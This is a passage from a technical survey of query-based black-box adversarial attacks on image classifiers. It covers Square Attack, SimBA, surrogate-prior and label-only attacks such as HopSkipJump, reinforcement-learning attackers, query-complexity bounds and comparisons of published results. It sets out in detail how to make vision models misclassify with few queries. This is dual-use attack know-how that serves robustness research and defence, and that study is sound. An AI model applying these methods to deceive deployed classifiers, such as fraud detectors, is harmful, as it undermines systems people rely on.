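The stripes in the first line are vertical and one pixel wide. For each stripe, the attacker picks a random sign for each of the three colours. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because they found that the standard image networks of the time, convolutional networks, were particularly sensitive to them. On one such network, VGG-16, the median number of queries was 1, so the stripes alone changed the label for at least half of the pictures.

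From then on, every proposal covers a square at a random position and gives each colour a single sign across the square. The attacker adds either $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ and clips the result. Adding $+2\epsilon$ moves a value at the lower limit to the upper one and leaves a value already at the upper limit unchanged. The perturbation therefore stays at one of its two limits, except where the picture is already close to pure black or white. SimBA starts from zero and approaches its limit in small steps, whereas Square Attack uses the whole allowance in each query. Square Attack can also undo a bad choice, because later squares can overwrite earlier ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues think both differences make SimBA need more queries.

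The squares start large and shrink. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the first squares cover 5% of the picture, and the attack halves this share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. In a 224-by-224 picture, the side of the square falls from 50 pixels to 35, 25, 18, 13, 9, 6, 4 and 3. A large square can change the margin a lot while the perturbation is still poor. Later, it would overwrite too much of the perturbation that already works, so the attacker makes smaller corrections.

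An L2 limit requires a different proposal, because a larger change in one place leaves less for the rest of the picture. The attacker picks two square windows, erases the perturbation in one and uses the freed allowance in the other, which keeps the total norm exactly at the limit. The new pattern has two peaks of opposite sign and weakens with distance from them, because successful L2 perturbations tend to concentrate in a few places.

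#### What each choice contributes

Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the parts of the L-infinity design one at a time and tested each version against ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Every version succeeded on all the images, so they differed only in how many queries they needed.

| Shape of each change | Signs within the change | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
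|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Random for every value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Random for every value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

The average number of queries falls from 401 for scattered pixels with random signs to 73 for the full design. Grouping the pixels into a square lowers it to 153 on its own, while using one sign per colour lowers it only to 339. Together, the two changes save more than their separate effects would suggest, presumably because a single sign matters most when the pixels are adjacent. The stripes more than halve the median but lower the average by only a fifth, so they mainly help with easy pictures.

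Even the slowest version never failed, although it used no knowledge about which shapes disturb a network. It still kept the perturbation at its limit and followed the shrinking schedule. On this model, then, random search didn't need the squares to succeed, but they made it about five times faster.

#### Why squares

The argument for squares comes from how a convolutional network reads a picture. Its first layer slides small filters over the image. A filter of size $s$ by $s$ multiplies the numbers under it by fixed weights and adds them up. If the attacker changes some of those numbers by at most $\epsilon$, the filter's output changes by at most

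$$\epsilon\sum_{\text{changed positions}}|w_{ij}|,$$

and this bound is largest when the attacker has changed every number under the filter. The attacker doesn't know the weights, so the best plan is to choose a shape in which the filter fits completely at as many positions as possible. In a rectangle of $a$ by $b$ pixels, it fits at $(a-s+1)(b-s+1)$ positions. For a 3-by-3 filter and 36 changed pixels, this gives 16 positions in a 6-by-6 square, 14 in a 4-by-9 rectangle, 10 in a 3-by-12 strip and none in a 2-by-18 strip. Scattered pixels will almost never fill a whole filter. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a square, or the nearest thing to one, is the best shape for any number of pixels.

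The argument considers only the largest possible change in the output, which occurs only if the sign of each pixel's change matches the sign of the corresponding weight. Many filters detect edges, and their positive and negative weights nearly cancel, so they would barely react to a patch with a single sign except at its border. The argument therefore explains why the changed pixels should be close together, but not why their changes should share a sign, which Andriushchenko and colleagues justify by observation. The table suggests that the exact shape matters less than keeping the pixels together, since rectangles needed on average only 20 more queries than squares.

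Square Attack is easy to run. The attacker sets one number, the initial size of the squares, and needs no model of their own. They must fix the query budget in advance, because the schedule for shrinking the squares depends on it. The attack's main assumption is that the target is a convolutional network. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, ran it on a vision transformer, a newer type of network without sliding filters. It took a median of 102 queries, compared with 31 on the convolutional Inception v3, and they suspect that the stripes don't work well on transformers. The average was slightly lower on the transformer (204 against 221), so the attack had fewer quick successes there but didn't need more queries overall.

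### Borrowing a surrogate's gradient

An attacker who relies on surrogates alone can easily fail. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai's image service that used several surrogates at once, yet only 18% of its targeted examples transferred. A hybrid attack uses a surrogate to generate candidates and queries the target model to check them.

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, which Cheng, Dong and colleagues published in 2019, adds the surrogate to the random-direction estimate. Let $v$ be the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1. The attacker probes the target along directions of the form

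$$u_i=\sqrt{\lambda}\,v+\sqrt{1-\lambda}\;r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to $v$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacker relies on the surrogate. Near 0 the probes are almost entirely random, and at 1 they all point along the surrogate's gradient.

As in NES, the attacker multiplies each direction by the slope measured along it and averages. In a picture with $d$ numbers, the average tends towards

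$$\lambda\,(g\cdot v)\,v+\frac{1-\lambda}{d-1}\,g_\perp,$$

where $g$ is the target's gradient and $g_\perp$ is the part of it at right angles to $v$. The surrogate's direction enters with the weight $g\cdot v$, which comes from the target's own answers. If the surrogate points exactly the wrong way, $g\cdot v$ is negative and the attacker moves in the opposite direction, so nothing is lost. A useless surrogate is one whose gradient lies at right angles to the target's. The first term is then zero, and the attacker has spent part of each probe on a direction that doesn't affect the score.

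The right $\lambda$ therefore depends on how closely the two gradients agree, which the attacker can measure. A probe along $v$ gives $g\cdot v$, and a few random probes give a rough estimate of the length of $g$. Dividing the first by the second gives the cosine between the two gradients, and Cheng and colleagues derived a formula for the best $\lambda$ from it. Even a surrogate that points only slightly the right way is a much better guide than a random direction, which in a picture with 150,528 numbers is almost exactly at right angles to the gradient.

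Attackers can also use surrogates in other ways. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* starts the query attack from an adversarial example computed on the surrogate. Because this changes only the starting point, it works with any query attack and any kind of output, including labels alone. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe another method, which searches only combinations of several surrogates' gradients and so reduces the number of unknowns from the size of the picture to the number of surrogates. Suya and colleagues also list attacks that improve the surrogate during the attack, by training it on the target's outputs or by giving more weight to whichever surrogate best matches the target. A surrogate can also guide SimBA's draws.

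More recent attacks learn a prior from surrogates before the attack starts. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) describes several. CGAttack trains a generator to produce perturbations that fool surrogates, then adjusts part of the generator using queries to the target. MCGAttack trains the generator across many surrogate tasks so that it adapts to a new target after a few queries. DifAttack learns to separate the features that make a picture adversarial from those that determine how it looks, and searches only the adversarial features.

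A hybrid attacker needs a second network, hardware that can compute that network's gradients at every step, and often training data similar to the target's. Public models make the first two easy to get when the target classifies ordinary photographs. An attacker targeting a bank's fraud detector might find neither a model nor suitable data.

### When the model returns only a label

When a model returns only labels, nearly every slope that these methods measure is zero. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging a substitute score from noisy copies of the input, but they used 50 copies for each score and 50 scores for each gradient estimate, so one step took 2,500 queries.

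The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, needs only the model's predicted label, not its scores. The attacker starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise or, in a targeted attack, a real picture of the target class. They then move towards the original in small steps while staying on the wrong side of the boundary between the classes. In each step, they move a short way in a random direction, corrected so that the distance to the original stays the same, and then slightly closer to the original. If the label is still wrong, they keep the step. Otherwise they discard it and try another.

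This is random search with labels. The attacker can't see whether a step improved the score, but they can calculate the distance to the original without a query, so they use queries only to check that the picture is still misclassified. The attacker also adjusts two step lengths. If the boundary were perfectly flat at the current scale, about half of the sideways steps would leave the picture misclassified. When far fewer do, the boundary is curving away and the attacker shortens the sideways step. When steps towards the original keep failing, the attacker shortens those too.

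The code is about as simple as SimBA's, and the attacker needs no second model. But the attack takes many queries, because each answer is only a yes or no about a tiny step. Zhao and colleagues criticise it for the huge number of queries and for having no guarantee that it converges.

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2019, can estimate a gradient from labels because it does so at the decision boundary. In the first of each round's three stages, the attacker searches for the boundary on the line between the current misclassified picture and the original. They query the midpoint, keep the half that contains the change of label, and repeat. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length.

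At the boundary, small random changes land on both sides, so labels become informative. The attacker draws $B$ random directions and computes

$$\hat g=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\sigma u_b)\,u_b,$$

where $x_t$ is the current picture and $\phi$ is +1 if the model misclassifies its input and −1 if it doesn't. The attacker adds the directions that led to a wrong label and subtracts those that led to the right one, so the average points away from the true class. Anywhere else, $\phi$ would be the same for nearly every direction and the average would be almost pure noise, which is why the attacker has to find the boundary first.

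For the two directions in the NES example, labels alone give almost as good an estimate as scores. At a point where $z=0$, the direction $(1,1,-1,1)$ lowers $z$ and changes the label, so the attacker adds it. The direction $(1,-1,1,1)$ raises $z$, so the attacker subtracts it. The average is $(0,1,-1,0)$, which has a cosine of 0.39 with the best direction, compared with 0.41 for the estimate from scores. The only information missing from the labels is that the second direction had twice the effect of the first.

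In the last stage, the attacker moves the picture in the estimated direction, away from the boundary and into the wrong class. They try a long jump first and halve it until the label is wrong. The new picture may be further from the original than the last one, but the next search along the line to the original usually finds a closer boundary point. With 100 directions, a round takes about 115 queries, nearly all of them for the estimate. HopSkipJump uses more directions in later rounds, when the perturbation is already small and further progress needs a better estimate.

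The attacker has to write three routines instead of the Boundary Attack's one, and choose the number of directions and the length of the probes. They also have to assume that the boundary is smooth at the scale of the probes, because the average is meaningless if the boundary is jagged.

A third option is to treat the distance to the boundary as a score. For any direction, the attacker can measure how far they have to move from the original before the label changes. This distance varies smoothly even though the label doesn't, so they can search for the direction with the shortest distance using the same gradient estimates as score-based attacks. Zhao and colleagues and *Hybrid Batch Attacks* both credit this approach to a 2019 paper, and *Hybrid Batch Attacks* reports that it improved query efficiency significantly. Each measurement takes several queries, though, because the attacker has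 to locate the boundary.

Suya and colleagues found that, in this setting, gradient estimation does better when the aim is the smallest possible perturbation, while random search does better when the attacker only has to stay within a fixed limit, especially an L-infinity one. This makes sense because minimizing the perturbation requires a precise estimate of the boundary's direction, whereas an attack with a fixed limit can perturb the input up to that limit in any direction that works.

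### Attackers that learn during the attack

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Several recent black-box attacks use this method, with the perturbation as the action and a reward based on the model's output. In some of them, including one from 2025, the attacker first trains a program on many pictures and then uses it on new ones. Krone and colleagues object that this isn't the usual task, in which the attacker deals with each picture independently and with as few queries as possible. The advance training can still be worthwhile for someone with thousands of pictures to alter.

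Their own attack, RIBA, starts from nothing for every picture. It has two parts. The actor is a random generator of perturbations, with an adjustable mean and spread for each number. The critic is a very small neural network that takes a perturbation and predicts its reward, which is the margin on a logarithmic scale, as in ZOO, with the sign reversed. After five random perturbations to get started, each round goes as follows:

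1. The actor draws a perturbation, and the attacker sends the perturbed picture to the target.
2. The attacker stores the perturbation and its reward alongside all the earlier ones.
3. The critic trains on the stored results for 40 updates.
4. The actor adjusts its means and spreads for 120 updates, so that it produces perturbations the critic rates highly while keeping some variety.

Only the first step uses a query. The attacker can compute the critic's gradient exactly, so the critic is effectively a surrogate that the attacker builds during the attack from the target's outputs. The Gaussian process in the story about SimBA's origins would have played much the same role. The critic can be small because it only has to rank perturbations of one image. It has a single hidden layer of six units and about 18,000 weights.

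Krone and colleagues tested their design choices on 200 CIFAR-10 images. Removing the logarithm had the largest effect, raising the average from 107 queries to 579. Reducing the actor updates between queries from 120 to 20 raised the average only to 120 queries. RIBA needed fewer queries than Square Attack on CIFAR-10, but more on average on both networks tested on ImageNet.

RIBA also lets the attacker send several queries at once, which the SimBA loop can't do for a single picture. With batches of 8, the attack finished after 24 batches on average, or 192 queries, and with batches of 64 it finished after 13 batches, or 832 queries. The larger batches might suit an attacker who is short of time but not of queries. Krone and colleagues call this property unique to their attack, which is a slight overstatement, since the probes for an NES or HopSkipJump estimate don't depend on each other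 either and can be sent together.

RIBA has nine settings besides the query and perturbation limits. Krone and colleagues tuned these on one CIFAR-10 model and used the same values for all the other models. To limit computation on ImageNet, they generated perturbations at 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them, as ZOO does. They give no running times, so it is unclear how long the 160 training updates per query take.

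Song and colleagues' 2026 attack makes plausible edits to an image instead of random pixel changes. A language model that can read images proposes one change to the background, one to the weather and one to materials or colours. An image generator makes each edit, and the attacker queries the target with the results and computes the margin. The attacker then combines the best proposal with the others one at a time, keeping a combination only if it improves the margin. In the next round, the attacker tells the language model which proposals did well and which did badly. The attack uses at most 100 queries.

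The attack accepts changes by the same rule as SimBA and is more sophisticated only in how it proposes them. Each proposal requires running a large image generator, which Song and colleagues did on a data-centre graphics card. The edits have no norm limit, so the query counts aren't comparable with those of the other attacks. The attacker instead uses the language model to check whether the edited picture looks natural and still shows the same object. Because the same model proposed the edit, this check may allow a change that a person would consider a different picture.

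## What theory says a query can reveal

Gradient estimation uses the size of each score change, which SimBA ignores. Guo and colleagues did not calculate how much this extra information helps, but it can be worked out from their algorithm and the approximation behind it, that the score changes linearly.

### SimBA on a linear score

Suppose that $f_y(x+\delta)=f_y(x)+g\cdot\delta$ holds exactly, for a picture of $d$ numbers. One of the two signs then always helps, so drawing the $i$-th basis direction lowers the score by $\epsilon|g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the gradient's component along it. The average over the whole basis is $\epsilon\|g\|_1/d$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the components. After $T$ random draws, SimBA has lowered the score by about

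$$\epsilon\,\frac{T}{d}\,\|g\|_1$$

with a perturbation of norm $\epsilon\sqrt T$. An attacker who knows the gradient can take one step of the same norm straight downhill, which lowers the score by $\epsilon\sqrt T\,\|g\|_2$. SimBA therefore achieves the fraction

$$\frac{\sqrt T\,\|g\|_1}{d\,\|g\|_2}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{2T}{\pi d}}.$$

The approximation assumes that the components are roughly Gaussian, so that their average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ of their root mean square.

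In the earlier example with four inputs, SimBA used three of the four directions and achieved 84% of what an exact gradient step of the same length would have. For a 224-by-224 colour picture, $d$ is 150,528, and 1,000 draws achieve only about 6.5%, because the attacker has tested fewer than 1% of the directions.

SimBA can succeed despite this because many pictures lie very close to a decision boundary. Guo and colleagues' intuition is that when the boundary is near, the attacker doesn't have to choose the direction carefully. At 6.5%, an L2 limit of 5 is enough to flip any picture that an exact gradient step of about 0.33 would flip.

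The Gaussian assumption matters for the pixel basis. If every component had the same size, the fraction would be $\sqrt{T/d}$, or 8.2%. If 1% of the pixel values held the whole gradient, it would fall to about 0.65%, because most draws would land on values that don't affect the score. Randomly oriented directions avoid this problem. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, analysed an attacker who adds up $q$ random orthogonal directions, each with the sign that helps. They proved that the expected cosine with the true gradient is

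$$\sqrt{q}\;\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\Gamma\bigl((d+1)/2\bigr)\sqrt\pi}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi d}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. This is SimBA's fraction again, and it holds for any gradient.

An attacker who sees only labels can start at the decision boundary, turn the direction of the perturbation slightly, and check whether the picture is still misclassified. This single query gives the sign of the change in distance to the boundary. A SimBA attacker therefore learns no more from a confidence score than a label-only attacker at the boundary learns from a label, although the label-only attacker must also use queries to find the boundary.

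### The same queries spent on an estimate

The alternative is to spend the queries on an NES-style estimate from $n$ random Gaussian directions. The estimate points along $g$ in expectation, and its expected squared length is $\|g\|_2^2\,(n+d+1)/n$. Its cosine with the gradient is therefore about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d+1}}.$$

On a linear score, the cosine also equals the fraction of an exact step's effect that the attacker achieves, which is 8.1% for 1,000 directions.

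| Method | Queries for 1,000 directions | Fraction of an exact step | Fraction with 1,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | about 1,500 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Two-sided estimate | 2,000 | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| One-sided estimate | 1,001 | 8.1% | 9.9% |

With the same number of queries, the two-sided estimate is barely better than SimBA, while SimBA would need about 2.3 times as many queries to match the one-sided estimate. But the one-sided estimate is also the one that failed on most pictures in Hayes's tests when the probes were too long, and that weakness doesn't appear when the score is linear.

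Using the same probes more cleverly would not help much. Ma and colleagues restate the known result that the best gradient estimate from a set of directions is the gradient's projection onto their span. For $n$ random directions, this projection has a cosine of about $\sqrt{n/d}$ with the gradient, or 0.082 for $n = 1{,}000$. This agrees with the proof by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry that NES is close to optimal without a prior.

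This comparison holds only under the L2 norm. Under an L-infinity limit, plain estimation does much better than SimBA, even on a linear score. The best perturbation moves every number by the full allowance, but after 1,000 draws the pixel version of SimBA has moved only 1,000 of them, so it achieves a fraction $T/d$, or 0.66%, of the best possible change in the score. An attacker who moves every number according to the sign of the 1,000-direction estimate achieves about 8.1%, 12 times as much.

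### How much one answer can tell

Information theory gives a more general limit. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models, proves that the minimum number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to the information each reply gives about what the attacker wants to know. The same reasoning sets a minimum number of queries for any attack that, like SimBA, uses only yes-or-no answers.

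Suppose that the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. An attacker who asks $N$ yes-or-no questions can end up with at most $2^N$ different perturbations. The chance that any one of them has a cosine of at least $c$ with the gradient is at most $e^{-dc^2/2}$. For an even chance of reaching $c$, the attacker therefore needs at least about

$$N\approx\frac{d\,c^2}{2\ln 2}$$

questions. To reach SimBA's 6.5% on the 224-by-224 picture, that is about 460 questions, compared with SimBA's 1,500 queries. A third of those 1,500 are unnecessary on a linear score, since a failed addition already proves that subtracting will work. Without a prior, then, no attack based on yes-or-no answers could beat SimBA by much more than a factor of three.

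Blind random noise needs far more queries than this minimum. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who draws random patterns of plus and minus signs, each independent of the last. It proves that exponentially many draws in $d$ are enough to find a pattern with a given cosine. For a 50% chance of finding one with a cosine of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image, its formula gives about 15 trillion draws. This is a loose upper bound, and a direct estimate from the Gaussian distribution gives about 47 million. SimBA reaches the same cosine after about 48 directions, or 72 queries.

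Liu and colleagues apply their theorem to a basic version of RayS, a label-only attack that flips one sign at a time and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer. But the theorem assumes independent draws, so it describes blind noise better than it describes RayS.

### What a prior is worth

All these limits assume that the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Suppose instead that they search only a subspace with $d/64$ dimensions, such as the 28 by 28 broadest wave patterns in each colour, and that the gradient's projection onto it has half the gradient's full length. The subspace has 2,352 dimensions, so after 1,000 draws SimBA achieves

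$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2\times1000}{\pi\times2352}}\approx26\%$$

of an exact step, four times as much as before. Without the prior, this would take 16,000 draws and about 24,000 queries. The prior therefore helps far more than the switch from SimBA to plain gradient estimation under the L2 norm.

Shrinking the space is not enough by itself. A random subspace of $d/64$ dimensions would contain about an eighth of the gradient's length, since $\sqrt{1/64}=1/8$, and this loss would exactly cancel the gain from having fewer directions. This fits the finding in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* that shrinking the space helped only when the low frequencies stayed in it.

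The assumption that half of the gradient's length lies in the low frequencies is hypothetical, and probably too high. With a fixed step, it would make the wave version of SimBA four times as fast as the pixel version, but the median query counts that Guo and colleagues report differ only by a factor of 1.6. If the linear model were exact, that factor would mean that about a fifth of the gradient's length lies in the low frequencies.

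The restriction also limits how far the attacker can go. Using all 2,352 directions achieves 40% of an exact step, and going further requires adding frequencies. The pixel version would need 37,632 draws to get that far, but it could then continue. This is one possible reason the wave version was faster on most ImageNet pictures but failed on a few.

A surrogate's gradient is another prior, and Ma and colleagues calculated its value for label-only attacks. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. If the attacker measures the slope along the surrogate's direction and combines it with $q$ random directions, the average squared cosine of the result is approximately

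$$\alpha^2+(1-\alpha^2)\,\frac{2q}{\pi d}.$$

With 1,000 random directions and $\alpha=0.1$, the cosine rises from 6.5% to about 12%. The surrogate's gradient is almost at right angles to the target's, but using that one direction helps as much as using about 2,400 random ones. For a 224-by-224 image, a surrogate improves the estimate when $\alpha$ is above about 0.002.

The attacker can also assume that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues used this to argue for giving every pixel in a square the same sign. Suppose the gradient is the same everywhere in an $h$-by-$h$ square. With a single sign, the pixels' effects add up and the score changes in proportion to $h^2$. With an independent random sign for each pixel, most of the effects cancel and the typical change is proportional to $h$, so in a 50-by-50 square a single sign has about 50 times the effect.

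When a block covers pixels whose gradients have opposite signs, changing them all in the same direction makes their effects cancel. Liu and colleagues call this "gain cancellation". RayS cuts the picture into equal halves, quarters and so on, regardless of where the gradient's sign changes. Liu and colleagues' attack, DPAttack, starts from a pattern that already has patches of constant sign and flips whole patches. They proved that it needs fewer queries than equal cuts when the gradient's signs also come in patches.

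DPAttack builds its starting pattern from the picture alone, without any queries. The attacker adds more noise at the frequencies that vary most across the picture, assuming the model is more sensitive to them. On ResNet-50, the average L-infinity distance to the decision boundary was 0.078 in the direction of this pattern, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise.

The theory behind the starting pattern is less convincing than this result. Liu and colleagues proved that the pattern aligns with the gradient on average if its frequencies match the model's sensitivities closely enough. On ResNet-50, the correlation between these frequencies and sensitivities was above 0.9 in both colour channels but only 0.03 in the brightness channel, where they found models to be much more sensitive. The pattern works on this network, but perhaps not for the reason the theorem gives.

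*Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) gives conditions under which an attacker has no useful prior. It considers an attacker who knows neither the training sample nor the random choices made during training. If the decision boundary varies unpredictably with these, the attacker needs many queries to find even half of the errors they could find with full knowledge of the model. The result depends on this unpredictability, so a model with a million inputs could still be easy to attack if every model trained for the same task had nearly the same boundary, because the attacker could study another model first.

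### What SimBA throws away

SimBA discards the size of each score change, any chance to undo a step, and any preference among the remaining directions.

In the linear model with Gaussian components, SimBA does only 80% as well as the best combination of the same directions, because it ignores the components' sizes. The gap disappears if the components are all the same size, and grows if a few are much larger than the rest. Ma and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested an attack that uses only the sign of the slope along the surrogate's direction. The attack gives this direction the same weight as each of the random ones, so with 50 directions, even a perfect surrogate produces an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is only $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14. An attacker with a good prior therefore has to measure sizes, although signs are good enough when the directions are about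 equally useful.

The linear model also shows how much less efficient an attack is when it has no preference among directions, as in the subspace calculation. Whether the attacker can learn a preference during the attack depends on the gradient. If its components are independent, the attacker cannot use the result of one draw to predict the next. If neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, a large fall at one pixel is a reason to try the pixels around it, but SimBA does not use this information.

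The cost of never undoing a step appears only on curved scores. On a linear score, a step that helped once helps forever, because its effect doesn't depend on the other steps. On a curved score it does. Suppose that changes of size $a$ and $b$ along two directions give the true class the probability

$$p=0.60-0.05a-0.15b+0.10ab,$$

and that each step has size 1. SimBA draws $a$ first and adds it, which lowers $p$ to 0.55. Adding $b$ then lowers $p$ to 0.50, and SimBA has used up both directions. Undoing the first step would lower $p$ further, to 0.45, and reversing it would lower it to 0.40. If SimBA had drawn $b$ first, it would have reached 0.40 without undoing anything.

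If a direction fails with both signs, either the score is curved or the direction has no effect. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, both signs failed much more often with single pixels than with broad waves, so the linear calculation is more reliable for waves. SimBA never retries these failed directions, although some might help after other steps have changed the slope.

### Does random search converge?

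Andriushchenko and colleagues proved a convergence result for random search in general. Let $F$ be the quantity the attacker wants to lower. The result assumes that $F$ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. The random proposals $\delta_t$ must average to zero and satisfy, for every direction $v$,

$$\mathbb E\|\delta_t\|_2^2\le C\gamma_t^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E|\delta_t\cdot v|\ge \kappa\,\gamma_t\,\|v\|_2,$$

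where $\gamma_t$ is the step size and $C$ and $\kappa$ are positive constants. The first condition keeps the proposals from being too long. The second requires them to have some component along every possible gradient. With step sizes $\gamma/\sqrt T$, the smallest expected gradient during the search satisfies

$$\min_{t\le T}\mathbb E\|\nabla F(x_t)\|_2\le\frac{2}{\kappa\gamma\sqrt T}\Bigl(F(x_0)-\mathbb E F(x_{T+1})+\tfrac12\gamma^2CL\Bigr).$$

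The proof uses the fact that the attacker never accepts a worse score. A proposal that points uphill therefore uses a query but doesn't increase $F$. A downhill proposal lowers $F$ by roughly its component along the gradient, minus a penalty for curvature. Since the total decrease can't exceed the difference between the first and last values of $F$, the gradient must become small at some point.

A guarantee of a small gradient is weak for an attacker. It means that the search has reached a nearly flat place, where the model may still give the right answer. The bound on the gradient also shrinks slowly, since halving it takes four times as many steps.

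The result doesn't cover Square Attack as people use it, because same-sign squares violate the second condition. If a gradient's values are equal in size and their signs alternate like the colours of a checkerboard, every 2-by-2 square contains two positive and two negative values, so a same-sign change to the square has no effect on the score. (The direction printed in the paper's appendix doesn't actually cancel in this way, but the checkerboard supports the same conclusion.) The proof does apply when every value in the square gets its own random sign, but that version needed about twice as many queries as the same-sign version on ResNet-50.

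The proof covers even the slower version only if the attacker can change the input by any amount, because it leaves out the norm limit and the clipping that enforces it. Its step sizes also shrink with the square root of the number of steps, whereas Square Attack always changes values by the full allowance and shrinks only the squares. ResNet-50 and many similar networks also use activation functions with a sharp corner, so their scores lack the smoothness the proof requires.

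SimBA would meet the conditions on proposals, with $C=1$ and $\kappa=1/d$, if it drew directions with replacement and chose each sign at random. The actual attack never draws a direction twice, so the search ends when the basis runs out, whether or not the gradient is small.

### An attack with a proof of success

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, set out to guarantee an adversarial example, which is a much stronger claim than reaching a flat place. Their attacker trains a surrogate for each picture they attack. They query the target on 300 pictures, consisting of the original and the closest matches from a random sample of 10,000, and train a small network to reproduce the answers. Each round then has three steps:

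1. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to find a picture that the surrogate misclassifies.
2. They send this picture to the target, and stop if it is fooled too.
3. If not, they add the picture and the target's answer to the training set, retrain the surrogate, and restrict the next search to a smaller region around the failed picture.

The proof requires three things of the surrogate. It must agree with the target on every queried picture, with half the gap between its top two scores above some margin $\mu$. Its scores must change by at most $G$ times the L-infinity distance moved. And in every round, the attacker must be able to find a picture in the current region that the surrogate misclassifies. If the first region has radius $r$ and each round shrinks the distance between successive candidates by at least a factor $t<1$, the attack succeeds within about

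$$\frac{\ln(rG/\mu)}{\ln(1/t)}$$

rounds.

After enough rounds, the new candidate is within $\mu/G$ of the previous one, which is too close for the surrogate to give them different labels. The surrogate misclassifies the new candidate, so it must also misclassify the previous one. But the surrogate has learned the target's label for the previous candidate, so the target must have misclassified it too, and the attack would already have stopped.

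The guarantee depends heavily on the third requirement. Once the region is smaller than $\mu/G$, the surrogate classifies everything in it the same way as the failed picture, so the attacker has nothing left to find there. The lemma therefore shows that either the attack succeeds by that point or the requirement fails. It can't show that a given model has an adversarial example within the limit, and if the model has none, the requirement fails. Chistyakova and Pautov say that users can check the assumptions in practice, and they name the third as one to weaken in future work.

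It is also unclear whether the guarantee covers their experiments, because they give no values for $\mu$ or $G$. They used $r=0.125$ and $t=0.99$. If the margin were 0.1 and the gradient bound were 10, the formula would give about 250 rounds. Their ImageNet budget of 500 queries leaves only about 200 after the first training set, and they test candidates in batches of ten. In the label-only test on ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on all 100 pictures, but the average L-infinity distance was 0.153, so at least some of the successful examples were outside the initial region that the proof assumes.

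## What controlled comparisons have found

On a linear score, SimBA needs about as many queries as a two-sided gradient estimate under an L2 limit, but far more than plain estimation under an L-infinity limit. In one test on real networks, SimBA performed far better than gradient estimation, but in another test on the same type of network it performed worse. Most of this difference comes from whether the experimenters limited the size of the perturbation and how they counted the pictures on which an attack failed.

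### SimBA without a size limit

Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly. They ran some of the rival attacks themselves, with default settings, and copied the figures for others from earlier papers. These are the results for untargeted attacks:

| Attack | Output it uses | Average queries | Average L2 norm | Success rate | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
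| Boundary Attack | label | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% | copied |
| Opt-attack | label | 71,100 | 6.98 | 100% | copied |
| Low-frequency boundary attack | label | 30,000 | 6.34 | 100% | own run |
| QL (NES) | scores | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% | own run |
| Bandits | scores | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% | own run |
| SimBA, pixels | scores | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% | own run |
| SimBA, waves | scores | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% | own run |

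The first three attacks receive only labels, so their high query counts are weak evidence about SimBA's search. Guo and colleagues list them separately and warn that the harder setting may explain the difference. QL and Bandits are the fair comparisons because both estimate gradients from scores. SimBA did better than both on all three measures, so it did not save queries by making larger perturbations.

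However, Bandits did unusually badly in this test. Andriushchenko and colleagues later ran it on ResNet-50 with an L2 limit of 5. It failed on 6.8% of the pictures and averaged 939 queries on the rest, compared with 19.5% and 5,251 in the table. They had first fixed a bug in the Bandits code, which didn't rescale a picture's colours the way the network expected before checking whether the network classified it correctly. But the bug can't explain the gap, because Bandits' developers had reported 9.7% and 993 queries before the fix. A larger query budget in the 2019 test could have raised the average, but it should also have lowered the failure rate. With either of the other two results, Bandits would have needed fewer queries per success than SimBA, although SimBA would still have succeeded more often.

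The QL results also look odd, because QL used more queries and failed more often on untargeted attacks than on targeted ones, even though untargeted attacks are easier. In the targeted tests by Guo and colleagues, it succeeded on 98.7% of the pictures with an average of 20,614 queries. This is probably because its default settings were chosen for targeted attacks, which Ilyas and colleagues designed it for.

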